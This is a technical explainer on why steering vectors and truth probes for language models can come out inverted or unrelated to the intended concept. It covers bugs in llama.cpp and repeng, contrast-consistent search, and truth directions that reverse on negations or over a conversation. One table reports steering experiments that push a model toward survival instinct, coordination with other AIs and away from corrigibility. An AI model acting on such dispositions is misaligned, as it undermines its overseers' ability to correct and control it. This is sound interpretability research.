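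Orienting each direction before adding any of them takes less computation than searching every combination of signs. Seven layers have 128 combinations, and each would need its own run on the validation examples. The code that Floyed adapted uses labels to orient the directions one layer at a time. Without labels, an analyst could compare neighbouring layers and flip any direction that has a negative cosine with the one before it. The signs would then agree wherever the cosines are well away from zero, and the coefficient search could correct the overall sign.

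## Two control-vector programs that returned inverted or unrelated directions

A control vector is a set of steering directions saved to a file, usually one for each layer of a model. Two open-source programs use PCA to make control vectors from a user's own prompts. One is *cvector-generator* (2024), part of llama.cpp, a project for running language models on ordinary computers. The other is Vogel's *repeng* (2024), a Python library whose vectors can be exported and used in llama.cpp. The llama.cpp tool could return directions with the wrong sign, and repeng could return a direction unrelated to the intended concept.

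### Why power iteration can return either sign

The llama.cpp tool reads a file of positive prompts and a file of negative prompts and pairs them line by line. It pads the shorter prompt in each pair with spaces, runs the model on both, and subtracts the negative activation from the positive one at every token position. Where the two prompts begin with the same words, the differences are zero and the tool discards them. It collects the remaining differences into one matrix for each layer except the last, then uses PCA to reduce each matrix to a single direction.

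To find that direction, the tool uses power iteration, which computes the leading eigenvector without computing all the others. The method starts with any non-zero vector x, multiplies it by the matrix A, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. *power iteration* (2025), a programmer's explanation of the method, begins by writing the starting vector as a mixture of the eigenvectors:

x = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ.

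Each multiplication by A multiplies each term by its own eigenvalue, so after t steps the vector is proportional to

c₁λ₁ᵗu₁ + c₂λ₂ᵗu₂ + … + cₙλₙᵗuₙ.

The first term grows fastest because λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, so it eventually determines the vector's direction. In PCA the eigenvalues are never negative, so the first term keeps the sign of c₁, the dot product of the starting vector with u₁. The method converges to u₁ if c₁ is positive and to −u₁ if it is negative.

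For example, suppose A multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. Ignoring the rescaling, the start (0.1, 1) becomes (0.4, 1), then (1.6, 1), then (6.4, 1), and approaches the direction (1, 0). The start (−0.1, 1), only 11 degrees away, becomes (−6.4, 1) after three steps and approaches the opposite direction, (−1, 0).

If the starting vector is random and equally likely to point either way, each sign has a probability of one half. A short function in *candle-mi 0.1.6*, another software library, draws a random starting vector, runs the multiplications and returns the result without orienting it.

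A second problem arises when λ₂ is close to λ₁. Each step multiplies the second term's size, relative to the first, by λ₂/λ₁. After 1,000 steps, the llama.cpp tool's default limit, that relative size falls to a negligible 0.00004 of its starting value if λ₂ is 99 per cent of λ₁, but only to 0.37 if λ₂ is 99.9 per cent of λ₁. In the second case, the output is still a mixture of two eigenvectors, in proportions that depend on the starting vector.

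### The inversion in llama.cpp

The tool was added to llama.cpp on 15 June 2024 in a change called *Add `cvector-generator` example*. According to its development log, an early version wrote a file that loaded correctly but made the model produce gibberish. A reversed direction is harder to notice than gibberish, because the model can still write fluently while moving away from the intended behaviour.

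Ten days later, Xuan Son Nguyen added a second extraction method in the project's pull request 8069 (*cvector*). With the option `--method mean`, the tool averages the differences at each layer and rescales the average to length one. Each difference is positive minus negative, so the labels determine the direction's sign.

Nguyen kept PCA as the default and left the comment "The output vector is randomly inverted" at the end of the power-iteration function. The multiplication and rescaling steps are deterministic, so the randomness most likely comes from the starting vector. A link below the comment leads to a proposed solution in the pull request's discussion. The pull request's list of edits includes "fix inverted vector" and later "remove inverted pca hotfix", which suggests Nguyen wrote a temporary fix and removed it before the merge.

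One way to fix the fault is to apply EasySteer's mean rule at each layer, since llama.cpp already has code that computes the average difference.

The fault probably remains in llama.cpp's *cvector-generator*. As of March 2025, the last edit to its PCA file was a December 2024 fix for compiler warnings. A later listing shows only one more change, a move to another folder in May 2025. The main program, *cvector-generator.cpp*, still had no sign check in the version that Debian packaged in early 2026. It passes the PCA output straight to the function that writes the file. A correction made inside the PCA file after May 2025 could have fixed the problem.

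People who follow the instructions in llama.cpp's *README.md* would encounter the fault, because the standard examples use PCA, with the mean offered as an alternative. Control vectors are still maintained, and a 2026 release of llama.cpp extended them to more models.

### Why a reversed layer is worse than a reversed file

A negative coefficient can correct a file in which every direction is reversed. But the tool runs power iteration separately at each layer, so it can reverse the directions at some layers and not others. No single coefficient then corrects every layer, as with the LAT variant in *SteeringSafety*.

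The instructions that came with *cvector* apply a vector at layers 10 to 31 with a strength of 0.8. If each of those 22 layers starts from a fresh random vector and is equally likely to get either sign, all 22 signs would agree in only about one file in two million. If every layer also had an equal effect on behaviour and the effects added up, they would cancel exactly in about 17 per cent of files. The average size of the net effect would be that of 3.7 layers out of 22.

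Using the same random start at every layer would reduce conflicts but not eliminate them. If the correctly oriented directions at two neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.9, a start drawn uniformly from all directions has an 86 per cent chance of giving them matching signs. Across 22 layers, the sign would still change from one layer to the next about three times on average.

The cancellation can happen in the activations themselves. In most language models, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a vector added at layer 10 is still partly present at layer 11. If the directions at those layers have length one and a cosine of 0.9, adding both with the same sign moves the activation by about 1.95. If one is reversed, the activation moves by only about 0.45, and much of that movement is along the difference between the two directions.

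Raising the coefficient to compensate can degrade the model's output. In one example from vgel's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, an honesty vector worked with a coefficient of 2, but at 3 the model repeated the same phrase about a global pandemic. That vector presumably pointed the right way. In a file with conflicting signs, a larger coefficient also enlarges the displacements that point the wrong way.

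A user can repair an existing file by making a second one from the same prompts with `--method mean`, then flipping the PCA direction in each layer where the two directions have a negative dot product. If the dot product is close to zero, the PCA direction has little to do with the average difference, and flipping it won't make it useful.

### How repeng builds and orients its vectors

Theia Vogel (vgel) first released repeng in January 2024. The library uses a version of Zou and colleagues' reading-vector method, with the same kind of paired honest and dishonest prompts. For an honesty vector, Vogel ends both prompts in each pair with the same fragment of a factual statement. The fragments come from about 300 statements cut off at many different points. The library records the activation at the last token of each prompt, subtracts the negative prompt's activation from the positive prompt's,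 and takes the first principal component of the differences at each layer.

vgel promises that a positive coefficient will make the model act like the positive examples. PCA cannot guarantee this by itself, so the library has to orient each component. Some of the code in *repeng* comes from the repository of Zou and colleagues, whose reader sets the sign by a majority vote over labelled examples.

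*Two bugs in repeng*, a July 2026 report by a developer building on the library, describes two faults in its PCA code. The first could make PCA discard the concept, and the second could make it return a different vector each time; neither was a sign error.

### When PCA subtracts the concept

In the first report, issue 77 in the repeng repository, a developer wanted a vector for oceans. The developer used "Tell me about oceans." as the positive prompt in every pair and varied the negative prompt over a list of baseline words.

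Let p be the activation for the fixed positive prompt and nᵢ the activation for the i-th negative one. The difference is p − nᵢ, and the average difference is p − n̄, where n̄ is the average negative activation. That average is the difference in means, which is the vector the developer wanted. But PCA subtracts it from every difference before looking for directions of variation:

(p − nᵢ) − (p − n̄) = −(nᵢ − n̄).

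The positive activation p no longer appears, so the first component describes only how the baseline words differ from one another and would be the same for any positive prompt.

In the developer's tests, repeng's vector had an absolute cosine similarity of 1.000 with the first principal component of the negative activations at every layer. This result follows from the algebra for any model, so it confirms that the code centres the differences but doesn't show how the model represents oceans.

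The developer also split the data in half and compared the directions from the two halves. Their cosine was about 0.1 to 0.4 for PCA and about 0.98 for the difference in means. The low PCA cosines suggest that the baseline words had no strongly dominant direction of variation. The high cosine for the difference in means doesn't show that it captured the intended concept, because both halves contained the same positive activation p, and any fixed prompt far from the baseline words would produce a stable difference.

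Choosing a sign for the component doesn't help. Suppose the differences are (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 2) and (3, −2), and the concept lies along the first coordinate. The difference in means is (3, 0). PCA subtracts it, leaving (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the first component is the second axis. Two of the original differences project positively onto that axis and two project negatively, and their average projection is zero, so neither a majority vote nor the mean rule determines a sign. Either sign would be useless for steering toward the concept.

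Without centring, the top direction is the one along which the sum of squared projections is largest. In this example that is the first axis, with a sum of 36 against 10 for the second. Two other procedures give the same direction:

| Procedure | Sum of squares on the first axis | Sum of squares on the second axis | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences, not centred | 36 | 10 | First axis, the concept |
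| Differences, centred | 0 | 10 | Second axis |
| Each difference together with its negative | 72 | 20 | First axis, the concept |
| Activations centred within each pair | 18 | 5 | First axis, the concept |

Including the negative of each difference makes the overall mean zero, so centring changes nothing. EasySteer's first PCA variant centres within each pair, which produces each half-difference and its negative, so its sums are a quarter as large.

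*train with library*, a script for extracting emotion directions, includes both each difference and its negative, following the convention of *Steering vectors for transformer language models in Pytorch / Huggingface*, a package that trains and applies steering vectors. The script then flips the component if the original differences have a negative average projection onto it. In the example, if the solver returned (−1, 0), the average projection would be −3 and the script would return (1, 0). A comment beside this step describes the result as aligned with "most deltas", which would be a majority rule, but the code uses the average. The two rules can disagree, as the earlier example of five pairs showed.

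Leaving out the centring doesn't guarantee that PCA finds the concept. Gallagher, O'Sullivan and Palacios (2020), in *The Effect of Data Centering on PCA Models*, point out that the first component of uncentred data can point toward the mean but is not the mean. Uncentred PCA chooses the unit vector u that maximises the average squared projection, which is the variance along u plus (u·m)², where m is the mean. If the differences were (3, 4) and (3, −4) in equal numbers, the average square would be 9 on the first axis and 16 on the second. Uncentred PCA would choose the second axis, although the difference in means would be (3, 0).

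### Why ordinary use of repeng can still work

*Two bugs in repeng* covers only pairs with a constant positive prompt, not the library's usual pairs, in which both prompts vary. PCA also centres the differences within the usual pairs, but the concept can survive centring if its strength varies from pair to pair.

Suppose changing "untruthful" to "honest" always shifts the activation in the same direction, by 1 unit for half the sentence fragments and by 3 units for the rest. The average shift is 2, so centring leaves shifts of −1 and 1. PCA can still find the direction if no other direction has a variance greater than 1. Without centring, the average squared shift would be 5, making the direction much easier to detect.

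This may be why the vectors in vgel's demonstrations had visible effects. It also means the method depends on the concept being expressed unevenly, since centred PCA cannot detect identical shifts.

### A solver that changes the vector on every run

The second report, issue 78, is about the algorithm that computes the component. repeng uses scikit-learn's automatic solver setting, which selects a randomised solver for activations with more than 500 entries. This solver multiplies the data by a small set of random vectors to find a subspace that probably contains the leading directions, then searches only within that subspace. repeng did not set a random seed, so the same inputs could give a different vector each time.

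The developer found that the vector barely changed between runs for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90, or angles of about 59 to 26 degrees. A sign ambiguity alone would give a cosine of 1 or −1, so the axis itself differed between runs.

In pull request 79, the developer proposed a one-line fix that selects the full solver. The post does not mention a response from the library's maintainer. The newest release listed on the *repeng* page of piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, is version 0.4.0 from December 2024.

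The full solver would make repeated runs agree, but the data would determine a weak concept's direction no better than before. Large changes between runs are a sign of a small eigengap, and without them the user would need to resample the prompts to see the instability.

Randomness can also enter before the solver runs. *train with library* uses a full solver, but it draws its negative examples with a seed that combines a nominal value of 0 with the output of Python's built-in `hash` function for the emotion's name. By default, that output changes each time Python starts, so two runs with the same settings can use different negative examples and produce different vectors.

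### Why the difference in means beat PCA in Im and Li's tests

The repeng report recommends using the difference in means for a fixed positive prompt. Im and Li compared that method with PCA on seven behaviours under more ordinary conditions. They extracted and added every vector at layer 13, which had worked best in preliminary tests. For each method, they used validation questions to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3, then measured performance on separate test questions. They repeated this with multipliers between −0.5 and −3 to steer the model away from each behaviour.

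The table gives the accuracy after steering toward the behaviour and the gap between positive and negative steering, calculated from the average probability the model assigned to the target answer. "One-boxing" is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about facing a highly accurate predictor.

| Behaviour | Accuracy, difference in means | Accuracy, PCA of differences | Accuracy, classifier | Gap, difference in means | Gap, PCA of differences | Gap, classifier |
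|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 52 | 55.0 | 22.5 | 20.4 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 68 | 82 | 61.4 | 12.8 | 42.3 |
| One-boxing | 64 | 48 | 50 | 33.2 | 9.4 | 17.2 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 80 | 64.3 | 1.4 | 30.5 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 36 | 50.4 | 3.6 | 22.7 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 44 | 39.6 | 20.8 | 8.6 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 54 | 35.6 | 9.5 | 20.0 |

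The difference in means beat PCA by only six percentage points on survival instinct and wealth seeking. The accuracies Im and Li report for these questions are all even percentages, as they would be if each behaviour had 50 test questions. In that case, each six-point lead amounts to three questions.

A reversed sign does not explain PCA's poor results, because all seven gaps are positive. If the PCA directions had pointed the wrong way, positive steering should have lowered the probability of the target answer and negative steering should have raised it, making the gaps negative. The gaps for refusal and self-awareness are so small, though, that adding the direction had almost the same effect as subtracting it.

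Im and Li attribute this to the direction of greatest variance being different from the direction of the behaviour. When they plotted the corrigibility activations along each vector, the positive and negative examples separated clearly along the difference in means and the classifier's weights, but not along the PCA directions. The two classes differed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one PCA found, as in the example with (3, 1) and (3, −1).

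The experiment's PCA method centres the positive-minus-negative differences, which removes their average, and then takes the component with the highest variance. The original method of Zou and colleagues kept that average by reversing every second difference before centring. The experiment is therefore good evidence against applying centred PCA to differences that all point from negative to positive, but weaker evidence against the original reading vector.

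The vectors also had different lengths. Im and Li scaled the PCA directions to a length of one, kept the difference in means at its natural length, and based the length of the classifier's vector on the spread of the activations along it. The multiplier could not exceed 3 for any of them. If a difference in means had a length of 10, it could displace the activations by up to 30, while a PCA direction could displace them by at most 3. Im and Li attribute the classifier's weaker results on corrigibility to its vector's length, since its direction was similar to the difference in means. Length could also explain some of PCA's disadvantage, but measuring how much would require a comparison at equal displacement.

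The difference in means also had a smaller advantage outside multiple-choice questions. When the model wrote free-form answers and GPT-4 rated them, the difference in means had the largest effect on four behaviours and the classifier on the other three. For corrigibility, the gap between positive and negative steering on GPT-4's scale was 7.58 points for the classifier, 2.28 for the difference in means and −0.16 for PCA of differences.

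Even where the difference in means performed best overall, it lowered the probability of the target answer on multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already favoured that answer. This happened for all seven behaviours, with drops of 7 to 53 percentage points. The result is consistent with Im and Li's theorem, which does not cover activations that were already positive.

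## Truth directions found without labels, and truth directions that reverse on new data

People who make control vectors label their own prompts, so they can check which way a direction points. Labels are harder to get for truth, because a lie detector would be most useful on questions that people cannot answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues therefore searched for a truth direction in unlabelled activations. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for an axis with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other, but doesn't identify which end is which.

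### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair of two texts, the question followed by "Yes" and the question followed by "No". One of the two texts is true. Burns and colleagues record the activation at the last token of each text.

The two activations differ in wording as well as in truth. To remove the difference in wording, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Suppose the first coordinate is 3 after "Yes" and −3 after "No", while the second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. "Are cats mammals?" then gives the pair (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" gives (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The averages are (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Subtracting them leaves only the difference in truth, with (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the first question and (0, −1) and (0, 1) for the second.

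In repeng, a similar subtraction removed the concept itself, because the concept pointed the same way in every pair. Here the subtraction keeps the information about truth, because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. If "Yes" were always right, the subtraction would remove that information along with the wording. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing the answers in each dataset, a step that uses labels.

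CCS then fits a probe, p = σ(θ·h + b), which converts each normalised activation h into a probability that the text is true. Writing p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller probability toward zero. The method averages the sum of the two terms over all questions, without using the correct answers.

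### Why the loss does not identify the true end

Replacing every p with 1 − p changes the expression inside the consistency term from p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 to its negative, 1 − p⁺ − p⁻. The square is the same, so the consistency loss does not depend on which end of the axis the probe treats as true.

Replacing every p with 1 − p changes the confidence term to min(1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)². If the pair is exactly consistent, 1 − p⁺ equals p⁻ and 1 − p⁻ equals p⁺, so this term is unchanged too. For example, the probability pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have a total loss of 0.01. The reversed probe is always among the candidates, because negating both θ and b replaces every p with 1 − p.

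When a pair of probabilities is inconsistent, replacing both with their complements can change the total loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, while their complements, 0.1 and 0.7, give 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The loss is lower for the complements because they add up to less than 1, regardless of which answer is correct. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ reverses the probe's answer but leaves both terms of the loss unchanged for any pair. Negating θ while keeping b swaps them whenever the two normalised activations are equal and opposite along θ, as in the example above.

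Burns and colleagues run the optimisation ten times, each from a random unit vector, and keep the run with the lowest loss. The sign of the resulting direction therefore probably depends on the random start, as it does in power iteration.

Burns and colleagues computed accuracy with both possible labellings of the predictions and reported the higher figure for each test set. A classifier that guessed at random on 400 questions, the size of most of their test sets, would average about 52 per cent under this rule, so the rule adds little to the reported accuracies. It has a more serious effect on tests of transfer, because a direction that was right about 70 per cent of film reviews and 30 per cent of science questions would score 70 per cent on both. They report that a probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent on other datasets, but we cannot tell from this figure whether the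 sign also transferred.

Their appendix suggests a way to find the true end without labels. If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one must be true and the other false, so "both are true" is false and "at least one is true" is true. The false end is therefore the one where the probe puts the "both" statements. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. The approach assumes that the probe still works on combined statements. If the word "both" shifted every score toward the same end, the rule could consistently choose the wrong sign. Comparing the "both" statements with the "at least one" statements would cancel any shift they share.

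### Consistency without truth

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prefix of absurd answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. These results suggest that the axis is often related to truth, although the loss doesn't guarantee it.

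In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained CCS on simple sentences and their negations, using a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The losses were low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At two of the three layers, the probes gave sentences without a negation an average probability of at least 0.96, and negated sentences an average of at most 0.04. These probes had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the loss because exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation.

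Normalisation should have prevented this, at least for a linear probe, because such a probe gives both classes the same average score once their averages have been removed. The probes used here had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could use other differences between the classes, such as their spread. Levinstein and Herrmann got similarly poor accuracy with a variety of methods and settings, so the hidden layer may not be the whole explanation.

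Their broader objection applies to any probe. The probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1, so truth is only one of many properties that pass the consistency test. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) rewrites CCS as an eigenvalue problem, which gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how contrast-consistent it is. Several strongly consistent directions would indicate that the pairs contain more than one yes-no feature, which a single CCS probe would not reveal.

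### The PCA variant and VINC-S

Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which subtracts each normalised "No" activation from its "Yes" partner and takes the first principal component of the differences. In the two-question example, the differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the component is (0, 1) or (0, −1). This method averaged 70.1 per cent, only 1.1 points below CCS. The contrast pairs therefore seem to account for most of CCS's performance, as *contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast* argues.

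The research group EleutherAI explained why PCA does so well without a consistency loss. For any direction w,

Var(w·h⁺ − w·h⁻) = Var(w·h⁺) + Var(w·h⁻) − 2 Cov(w·h⁺, w·h⁻).

PCA maximises the left-hand side, so it favours directions along which scores vary widely and, within a pair, a high score for "Yes" goes with a low score for "No". In the example, both variances are 1 and the covariance is −1, so the total is 4. Negating w changes none of these quantities.

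EleutherAI's own method, VINC-S, builds on this formula. The letters stand for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The method rewrites each statement in several ways, averages the activations of the paraphrases, and searches for the unit vector w that maximises wᵀAw. The matrix A is a weighted sum of four parts:

- Variance rewards directions along which different statements get different scores.
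- Invariance penalises directions along which paraphrases of one statement get different scores.
- Negative covariance rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation.
- Supervision rewards a large gap between the average true and average false activation in a labelled set.

The best w is the eigenvector of A with the most positive eigenvalue. Because the invariance part is a penalty, A can have negative eigenvalues, and plain power iteration can then converge on the wrong eigenvector. With eigenvalues of 2 and −3, for example, it would converge on the eigenvector for −3, which minimizes wᵀAw instead of maximizing it.

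The labels in A don't determine the sign. If δ is the difference between the true and false averages, the supervision part is proportional to (w·δ)², and squaring removes the sign of w·δ. EleutherAI therefore uses labelled examples a second time, choosing the sign by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and reversing the direction turns a score of 0.3 into 0.7.

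EleutherAI tested VINC-S on Quirky Models, a benchmark of 12 tasks associated with *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). The benchmark's models answer truthfully when the prompt contains "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". The team trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all layers.

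| Method | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|
| VINC-S, best settings | 0.648 |
| Difference in means | 0.63 |
| PCA-style baseline | 0.611 |

The lead over the difference in means is under 0.02, and the top score came from the best of many weight combinations, so selection may account for some of the lead. The best settings also gave no weight to negation consistency, the property that motivated CCS, and across all layers that term made the probes worse. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful" because it gave no evidence that any method generalised predictably better. The test is weakened by the fact that the probes read activations at the answer token, whereas the benchmark's fine-tuning covered activations up to the end of the prompt.

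### Probes that fail on the word "not"

Choosing the sign with labels guarantees that it is right for the labelled data. It can still be wrong elsewhere.

Levinstein and Herrmann showed this with supervised probes modelled on work by Azaria and Mitchell. They trained small neural networks on true and false statements about six topics, almost all without negations, then tested them on statements about a seventh topic and on negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

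| Layer, counting from the end | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 72.2 | 55.5 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 76.6 | 46.0 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 74.2 | 43.1 |

Five of the six scores on negated statements are below 50 per cent. A complete reversal would have turned 82.1 per cent into 17.9, so the drop to 37.3 suggests that only part of the signal reversed. After the researchers added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose to between 52.6 and 60.1 per cent, so the probes no longer pointed the wrong way but were still inaccurate.

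Marks and Tegmark suggest that a direction can reverse on negated statements because it represents how closely two names are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are equally closely associated in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false. Such a direction would therefore separate true from false correctly for statements like the first and backwards for statements like the second.

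The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability also changed sign. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, it was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. Probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some of the datasets where the correlation was negative.

Marks and Tegmark plotted a 13-billion-parameter model's activations for statements about cities and for the negations of those statements. In early layers, the direction from false to true in one set was opposite to that in the other. In later layers the two directions became perpendicular and finally aligned. Model size had a similar effect on the statements "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", which separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model and along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter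 one.

Training on statements together with their opposites improved classification but had mixed effects on steering. In the smaller model, adding negations to the data on cities raised the difference-in-means direction's score for making false statements look true from 0.77 to 0.85, but adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" data lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26.

### Two directions behind one reversal

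Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, separate the part of the signal that keeps its sign under negation from the part that reverses. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one. Neither vector has length one in this formula. Least squares gives both vectors directly from labelled data.

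For affirmative statements, the formula reduces to μ + τ(t_G + t_P), so the truth direction is t_A = t_G + t_P. For negated statements, it is t_N = t_G − t_P. Suppose t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2) and the averages are zero. The table gives dot products with three vectors. Rescaling a vector to length one would not change any signs.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0), the general direction | Score along (0, 1), the polarity-sensitive direction | Score along (1, 2), the affirmative direction |
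|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

An analyst with only affirmative statements would prefer the last column, which has the widest separation. It classifies every negated statement wrongly.

A smaller polarity component can be harmless. Along the direction (1, c), a true affirmative statement scores 1 + 2c and a true negated one scores 1 − 2c, so increasing c widens the separation on the training data while narrowing it on negated statements. The scores of negated statements still have the right sign at c = 0.25, are all zero at c = 0.5, and reverse beyond that. The direction at c = 0.5 is only about 27 degrees from the general truth direction.

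For the affirmative direction itself, whether the score reverses depends only on the lengths of the two vectors:

t_A·t_N = (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_P is longer than t_G, the truth direction for affirmative statements reverses on negated ones. If they are equally long, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are perpendicular, so the affirmative direction performs at chance on negated statements. If t_G is longer, the affirmative direction has the right sign on negated statements. These cases match the layers where Marks and Tegmark observed opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions.

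*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the change across layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10 per cent. If those shares are the squared lengths of two perpendicular vectors, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was about −0.58. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more. The paper concludes that Bürger and colleagues' two-dimensional subspace reflects a stage of processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

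Bürger and colleagues worked mainly at layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where true and false statements were furthest apart. They held out one of six topics at a time and learned the general and polarity-sensitive directions from the other five. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements well. The polarity-sensitive direction was highly accurate on affirmative statements but had almost zero accuracy on negated ones. The affirmative direction's failure on negated statements at this layer looked more like chance than reversal.

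They also ran PCA on the average activations for each topic, polarity and truth value. The first two components explained more than 60 per cent of the variance and had cosines of 0.87 and 0.93 with t_G and t_P (angles of about 30 and 22 degrees). This agreement was not inevitable, because PCA could return any pair of axes in the plane if the two vectors in the formula above were perpendicular and equally long, and there were equal numbers of each kind of statement. The variances along the two vectors would then be equal. The polarity labels distinguish t_G from t_P.

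The directions t_A and t_N span the same plane, but Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because true and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate only along t_G. Two dimensions may not be enough. After they removed both directions, true and false statements about cities were still linearly separable, and training with "and" statements recovered a further direction that worked on both "and" and "or" statements.

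The TTPD classifier uses the general direction for truth and a separate direction to adjust the threshold for negated statements. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of two alternatives. The last row gives accuracy on 104 unambiguous lies and truthful replies that the model produced in role-play scenarios.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9 | 94.5 | 82.3 |
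| Unseen "and" and "or" statements | 75.1 | 70.2 | 69.7 |
| Role-play lies and truthful replies | 95 | 79 | 73 |

Logistic regression trained on both affirmative and negated statements did as well as TTPD on unseen topics, so balanced training data seem to be enough for generalizing to new topics. TTPD did better on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Reversal during a conversation

A sign can also change within one context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained logistic regression to recognise factual answers to yes-no questions, using activations at the "Yes" or "No" token of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. They measured how well the direction separated answers later in a conversation by subtracting each non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's score and summing the differences.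 A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so a negative total means that the order has reversed.

In a short opening exchange, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave wrong answers to two questions. By the end of this exchange, the margin for new science questions was negative, and a direction for ethics had also reversed. The probes may have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the factual one.

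Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled by their factual answers, to the training data. This is analogous to adding negated statements. They then replayed two prewritten conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it makes mystical claims about chakras. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative in both.

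The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

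Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. When they added a final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the margin moved back toward the correct answers but did not become positive. The 12-billion-parameter model showed similar reversals, while the 4-billion-parameter model changed little.

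They also reran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90 per cent of general questions correctly with no conversation. This fixed each probe's sign, and keeping that sign unchanged afterwards allowed a reversal to appear. After the conversations, many of the probes scored below chance on general questions as well as on the topic. In interventions, a direction that pushed the model toward "Yes" with no conversation pushed it toward "No" after the conversation about chakras, but not after the one about consciousness.

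The experiments cover few conversations and don't establish whether the factual answer was still represented along some other direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives a reason to think endorsement and truth can be separate. A probe that distinguished statements believed in a past era from statements labelled "era-false" was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe.

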